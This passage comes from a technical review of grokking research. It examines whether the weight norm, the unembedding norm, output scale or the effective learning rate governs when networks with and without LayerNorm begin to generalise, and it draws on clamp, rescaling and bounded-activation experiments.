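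The narrow claim is therefore defensible, but it explains much less than the original hypothesis, because a plateau in the norm under weight decay would produce the same regularity. In the simple equilibrium model, the norm grows without limit as λ approaches zero. On that view, a rising norm without weight decay is the expected limit of the trend seen as λ decreases, not a separate kind of grokking.

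Quantities other than the weight norm may explain when grokking happens in both settings. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) proposes the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay raises it by shrinking the weights, but a higher learning rate also raises it, without any fall in the norm. In the paper's experiments, raising the effective learning rate triggered grokking at chosen points in training.

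A direct test of the narrow claim would be to train one network at several values of λ, including zero, using StableMax in every run so that rounding errors do not end training early. If the norm at grokking rose smoothly as λ fell and kept rising at zero, an equilibrium would explain the results better than a threshold. The results would support a threshold only if the norm at grokking stayed near one value as λ became small, even though the grokking delay changed.

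## Networks with normalisation layers

The strongest evidence that the weight norm affects when grokking happens comes from an MLP without LayerNorm. Many transformers contain LayerNorm layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. In those networks, much of the weight norm has little or no effect on the output, so their total norm is not directly comparable to the MLP's.

### Scale invariance under LayerNorm

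LayerNorm takes a vector of activations z, subtracts its mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, write it as

LN(z) = γ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where γ is a trainable gain, β is a trainable offset and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that z = Wx, and multiply the weights W by a positive number c. Then z, μ and σ all grow by the factor c, which cancels as long as ε is negligible:

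LN(cWx) = γ (cz − cμ) / (cσ) + β = LN(Wx)

The unembedding U, the last matrix in the network, turns the output of the final LayerNorm into scores. Nothing rescales the scores afterwards, so here the factor survives:

(cU) LN(h) = c · U LN(h)

A larger unembedding leaves the ranking of the answers almost unchanged but makes the network more confident, which changes the loss and its gradient.

A transformer is only partly scale-invariant. Its attention and MLP blocks add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which LayerNorm then rescales. Doubling one block's output therefore changes LayerNorm's output unless everything else that enters the sum is doubled too. The query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each position attends to the others, are not scale-invariant either, because larger ones make attention more sharply focused.

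Some transformers have a LayerNorm before each block and before the unembedding. If all the embeddings, weights and biases that feed directly into the residual stream of such a transformer were multiplied by ten after it had grokked, its total norm would be much larger, but it would give the same answers with the same confidence. If such networks grok at a common total norm, the reason must be how training sets the norm, not what the networks compute.

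### The unembedding norm at grokking

Truong, Doan and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model on modular addition, with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking had a coefficient of variation of 15–17% across training fractions, compared with 1–2% for their MLP. The total norm also shifted with the learning rate. The norm of the unembedding alone was much steadier, varying by 3–5% across training fractions and by 4% across a tenfold range of learning rates.

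Scale invariance may explain this. If rescaling a set of weights leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along those weights, so the loss doesn't favour any particular norm. Weight decay shrinks the weights and optimiser steps perpendicular to them increase their norm, so the norm depends on the learning rate and how long the network has trained. The loss does depend on the size of the unembedding, so its gradient can balance weight decay there.

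Truong, Doan and colleagues regard a variation of 15–17% as drift, while Manir and Rupa regard 14.5%, in a different comparison, as agreement.

The unembedding norm is steadier but still varies across tasks. It depends on weight decay and grows roughly as p^0.77, where p is the modulus, so doubling p raises the norm by about 71%. The unembedding has one weight vector for each possible answer. If these vectors kept the same length, doubling p would raise the norm by only 41%, so the vectors must also get longer.

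### Clamps on attention models

Without LayerNorm, the attention model responded to a clamp on its total norm much as the MLP had. Truong, Doan and colleagues held the norm at four values, with 16 seeds each, and every network grokked:

| Relative held norm, ρ | Total norm | Median grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 31.4 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 36.9 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 42.4 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 44.3 | 99,920 |

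Grokking times at the first three norms fit an exponential law with an exponent of 15.45 (95% confidence interval 14.84 to 15.98). At ρ = 1.20, grokking took 0.64 times the predicted number of steps; the MLP also grokked sooner than predicted at high norms. Networks held at ρ = 1.15 had seemed unable to generalise in an earlier experiment that stopped at 30,000 steps.

The MLP's exponent was about 7.5, so the attention model is roughly twice as sensitive. Its grokking time doubles with each 4.5% increase in the held norm, compared with 9% for the MLP. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 made the attention model take 103 times as long, but the MLP only 9 times as long. The law has the same form in both architectures, but the usual norm and the exponent differ and have to be measured for each, so a universal threshold would predict little.

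Depth may explain part of the difference, although the paper does not test this. The MLP multiplies its input by three weight matrices, while the longest path through the attention model contains about six. Raising all the weights by 15% would multiply the scores by about 1.5 through three matrices and about 2.3 through six. This is only a rough guide, because residual connections also create shorter paths. Clamping MLPs of different depths would test the idea.

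Clamping weight norms had much weaker effects in networks with LayerNorm. Truong, Doan and colleagues clamped one group of weights at a time, and holding the unembedding above its usual norm at most doubled the time to grokking. Clamping a group earlier in the network had a comparable effect. They conclude that with LayerNorm, the norm no longer controls when grokking happens.

However, the comparison changes which weights are clamped as well as whether the model has LayerNorm. The clamp covered all the weights in the model without LayerNorm but only the unembedding weights in the model with it. A fairer comparison would clamp the same weights in both. The unembedding clamp may also have failed to limit the size of the model's output scores. If the final LayerNorm has a trainable gain, as is usual, changes in the gain can compensate for the fixed unembedding norm.

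### One-time changes to the norm

In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) changed the norm of a four-layer transformer with LayerNorm, trained on addition modulo 97. Verma clipped the weight norm once to a preset value in one group of runs, reset two of the eight attention heads in another, and left a third undisturbed. Each group had ten seeds at each of two weight decay strengths. All the completed runs grokked, and one clipped run failed numerically.

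Truong, Doan and colleagues cite this experiment as a case in which clipping the norm had no effect, as their account of LayerNorm predicts. But the experiment mainly measured how much the attention heads differed from one another after grokking, not when the network grokked. Clipping did not change this difference significantly, although the estimated drop was nearly half as large as the drop from resetting heads. A single change to the norm also had little effect on timing in the MLP without LayerNorm, so a weak effect here would not show that LayerNorm was responsible.

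Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, swapped the total weight norms of pairs of one-layer transformers that had not yet grokked, while keeping the direction of each network's weights unchanged. Each network's grokking delay then moved about 30% of the way towards the other's. The effect disappeared when Truong swapped the norm of only one group of layers.

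In all 40 recombinations, the frequencies in the final embedding table were similar to those of the network that supplied the direction. The norm therefore affected when these networks generalised, but not which solution they reached.

### Bounded activations and the scale of the output

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) constrained the activations more tightly than LayerNorm does. The network rescales the residual stream to length 1 after the embedding and after every block. It also rescales the unembedding weights for each answer to length 1. Each answer's score is then a cosine multiplied by a fixed factor of 10, so it cannot exceed 10.

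On addition modulo 113 with a learning rate of 0.0001, transformers with LayerNorm grokked after 54,160 epochs on average. The bounded networks took 2,400 epochs with weight decay and 2,480 without it, and their training and test accuracy rose together. Normalising the unembedding of a LayerNorm network did not remove the delay. On the composition of permutations of five elements, none of the 20 bounded networks generalised within 100,000 epochs, while eight of ten LayerNorm networks did.

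Yildirim connects the speed-up to the norm-separation delay law, arguing that bounded activations prevent the network from forming a high-norm memorising solution. But the method does not bound the weights. The embeddings could grow a hundredfold without changing any output, because the network rescales them as soon as it uses them. The experiment is therefore a poor test of a threshold in the total weight norm.

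This evidence is more informative about the scale of the output. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, separated the parts of Yildirim's method by training networks with all 16 combinations of four settings: bounded activations, normalised unembedding weights, a score multiplier of 1 or 10, and weight decay on or off. With weight decay, unbounded networks could grok, but bounding the activations made grokking 8 to 37 times faster. Bounding was not enough by itself, since none of the 20 bounded networks with neither weight decay nor a normalised unembedding grokked within 50,000 epochs.

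Hampton and colleagues then varied the multiplier in networks with bounded activations, normalised unembeddings and weight decay. In these networks, the multiplier alone sets the largest possible score:

| Score multiplier | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1,280 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 580 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 820 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 5,480 |
| 100 | 9 of 10 | 7,422 |

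Output scale can therefore change the timing by more than a factor of ten even when the weights do not control it. Output scale may also explain why, in another of their comparisons, none of ten networks trained without weight decay grokked when LayerNorm replaced the length-1 constraint. LayerNorm on 128 activations initially gives a vector of length about 11.3, so a multiplier of 10 allows scores up to about 113 instead of 10.

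Output scale probably accounts for only part of the clamp's effect in the MLP. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 100 made grokking take about nine times as long, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the scale. Holding the MLP's norm 15% above its usual value would raise its scores by about 50%, which by the same proportion would make grokking take about 1.5 times as long, but it took 3.3 times as long. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways.

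Singh and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect in a transformer without LayerNorm, trained with AdamW at a fixed learning rate, where a larger score multiplier led to earlier grokking. That network could compensate for a larger multiplier by using smaller weights to produce the same scores, but the bounded networks could not.

The position of LayerNorm also affects how quickly a network generalises. Among the one-layer transformers that Singh and colleagues trained, those with LayerNorm only on the inputs to the MLP block generalised fastest. Normalising all the attention inputs helped only slightly, and normalising only the query and key inputs prevented generalisation within 10,000 epochs. Transformers with LayerNorm are therefore too varied a group to share one norm or one delay.

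### The effective learning rate

The norm can also affect training by changing the relative size of the updates. In a scale-invariant network, only the direction of the weights matters, and a step of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. The effective learning rate measures how much a step turns the weights. For Adam and similar optimisers, whose steps have a roughly fixed length, it is η/‖θ‖. For plain gradient descent it is η/‖θ‖², because the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow.

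*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, by Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that this ratio drives grokking, rather than the norm alone. They trained a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm on 20% of the addition table modulo 117. When the weight norm was free to change, the model generalised reliably only with strong weight decay. When they periodically rescaled the weights to their initial norm, it generalised quickly and consistently across seeds.

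This experiment does not separate the two explanations. The norm usually rises while a network fits its training data, so rescaling it to its initial value both keeps the relative updates large and holds the norm low. Given the clamp results, we would also expect the low norm to lead to early grokking.

After LayerNorm was added, the rescaled networks no longer generalised. Lyle and colleagues explain that LayerNorm enlarges the inputs to attention, which makes attention too sharply focused and hard to train. Rescaling prevents the network from compensating by shrinking its query and key matrices. Applying weight decay to the LayerNorm gains solved the problem. They conclude that a high effective learning rate is not sufficient and that the network must also be able to reach a smooth solution.

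Their best evidence comes from networks with LayerNorm whose weight matrices were rescaled to keep their norm fixed. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 triggered grokking even after several hundred thousand steps, while raising it to 0.001 did not. A fall in the norm of the weight matrices cannot have been the trigger, although the LayerNorm gains were still decaying.

Truong, Doan and colleagues reply by citing their experiment on the MLP, in which they held the weight norm fixed. A 53% higher norm delayed grokking about 19-fold, while an eightfold change in the learning rate changed the timing only about twofold.

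The reply has a gap, because holding the norm higher also makes the relative updates smaller. At a fixed learning rate, the highest clamp reduced the effective learning rate by 35% compared with the lowest. If grokking time were inversely proportional to the effective learning rate, that would lengthen it by only 53%, far less than 19-fold. Runs with different norms and learning rates allow a more direct check. The ratios here are calculated from the published settings:

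| Held norm | Learning rate | Learning rate ÷ norm | Median grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.001 | 0.000022 | 1,492 |
| 71.0 | 0.002 | 0.000028 | 23,168 |
| 71.0 | 0.008 | 0.000113 | 16,893 |

Compared with the networks in the first row, those in the second row had relative updates about 30% larger but took 16 times as long to grok. The networks in the third row had relative updates five times as large but took 11 times as long. The effective learning rate therefore cannot be what determines when this MLP groks.

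That conclusion does not extend to networks with LayerNorm. The MLP is not scale-invariant, so its norm affects the scores and the loss as well as the effective learning rate. In a scale-invariant part of a network, the norm matters almost entirely through the effective learning rate. Clamping single groups has twofold effects, which are small enough to be consistent with this. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the held norm would test the explanation, because the delay should then stay the same.

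### Comparing an MLP with a transformer

Manir and Rupa compared MLPs without LayerNorm to a transformer with it, using the RMS norm over all parameters. The transformer's output layer contains about 50,000 of its 3.25 million parameters, or 1.5%. The RMS norm therefore mostly reflects the other weights, and LayerNorm removes much of the effect of their scale. In the MLPs, the scale of every layer affects the scores.

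A similar RMS norm in the two architectures is therefore weak evidence that they grok in a similar state. The difference in their total norms at grokking, about 24 for a wide MLP and 46 for the transformer, is also weak evidence against a common norm, because it could come from weights whose scale hardly matters. This problem does not affect differences within one architecture without LayerNorm, such as the rise in the MLP's norm with the modulus.

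Using the same weight decay for both architectures does not make the comparison fair either. Verma estimated that half the runs would grok within 10,000 epochs at a weight decay of about 0.008 for a small transformer, averaged over four operations, and 0.051 for a four-layer MLP on addition. All runs used AdamW with the same learning rate.

Truong, Doan and colleagues recommend using the unembedding norm in networks with LayerNorm. The norm works for comparing such networks with one another, but it has no exact counterpart in an MLP, where larger hidden activations can make up for a smaller output matrix. The margin between the correct answer's score and the next highest score, recorded at the grokking step, would be easier to compare because it has the same meaning in both architectures.
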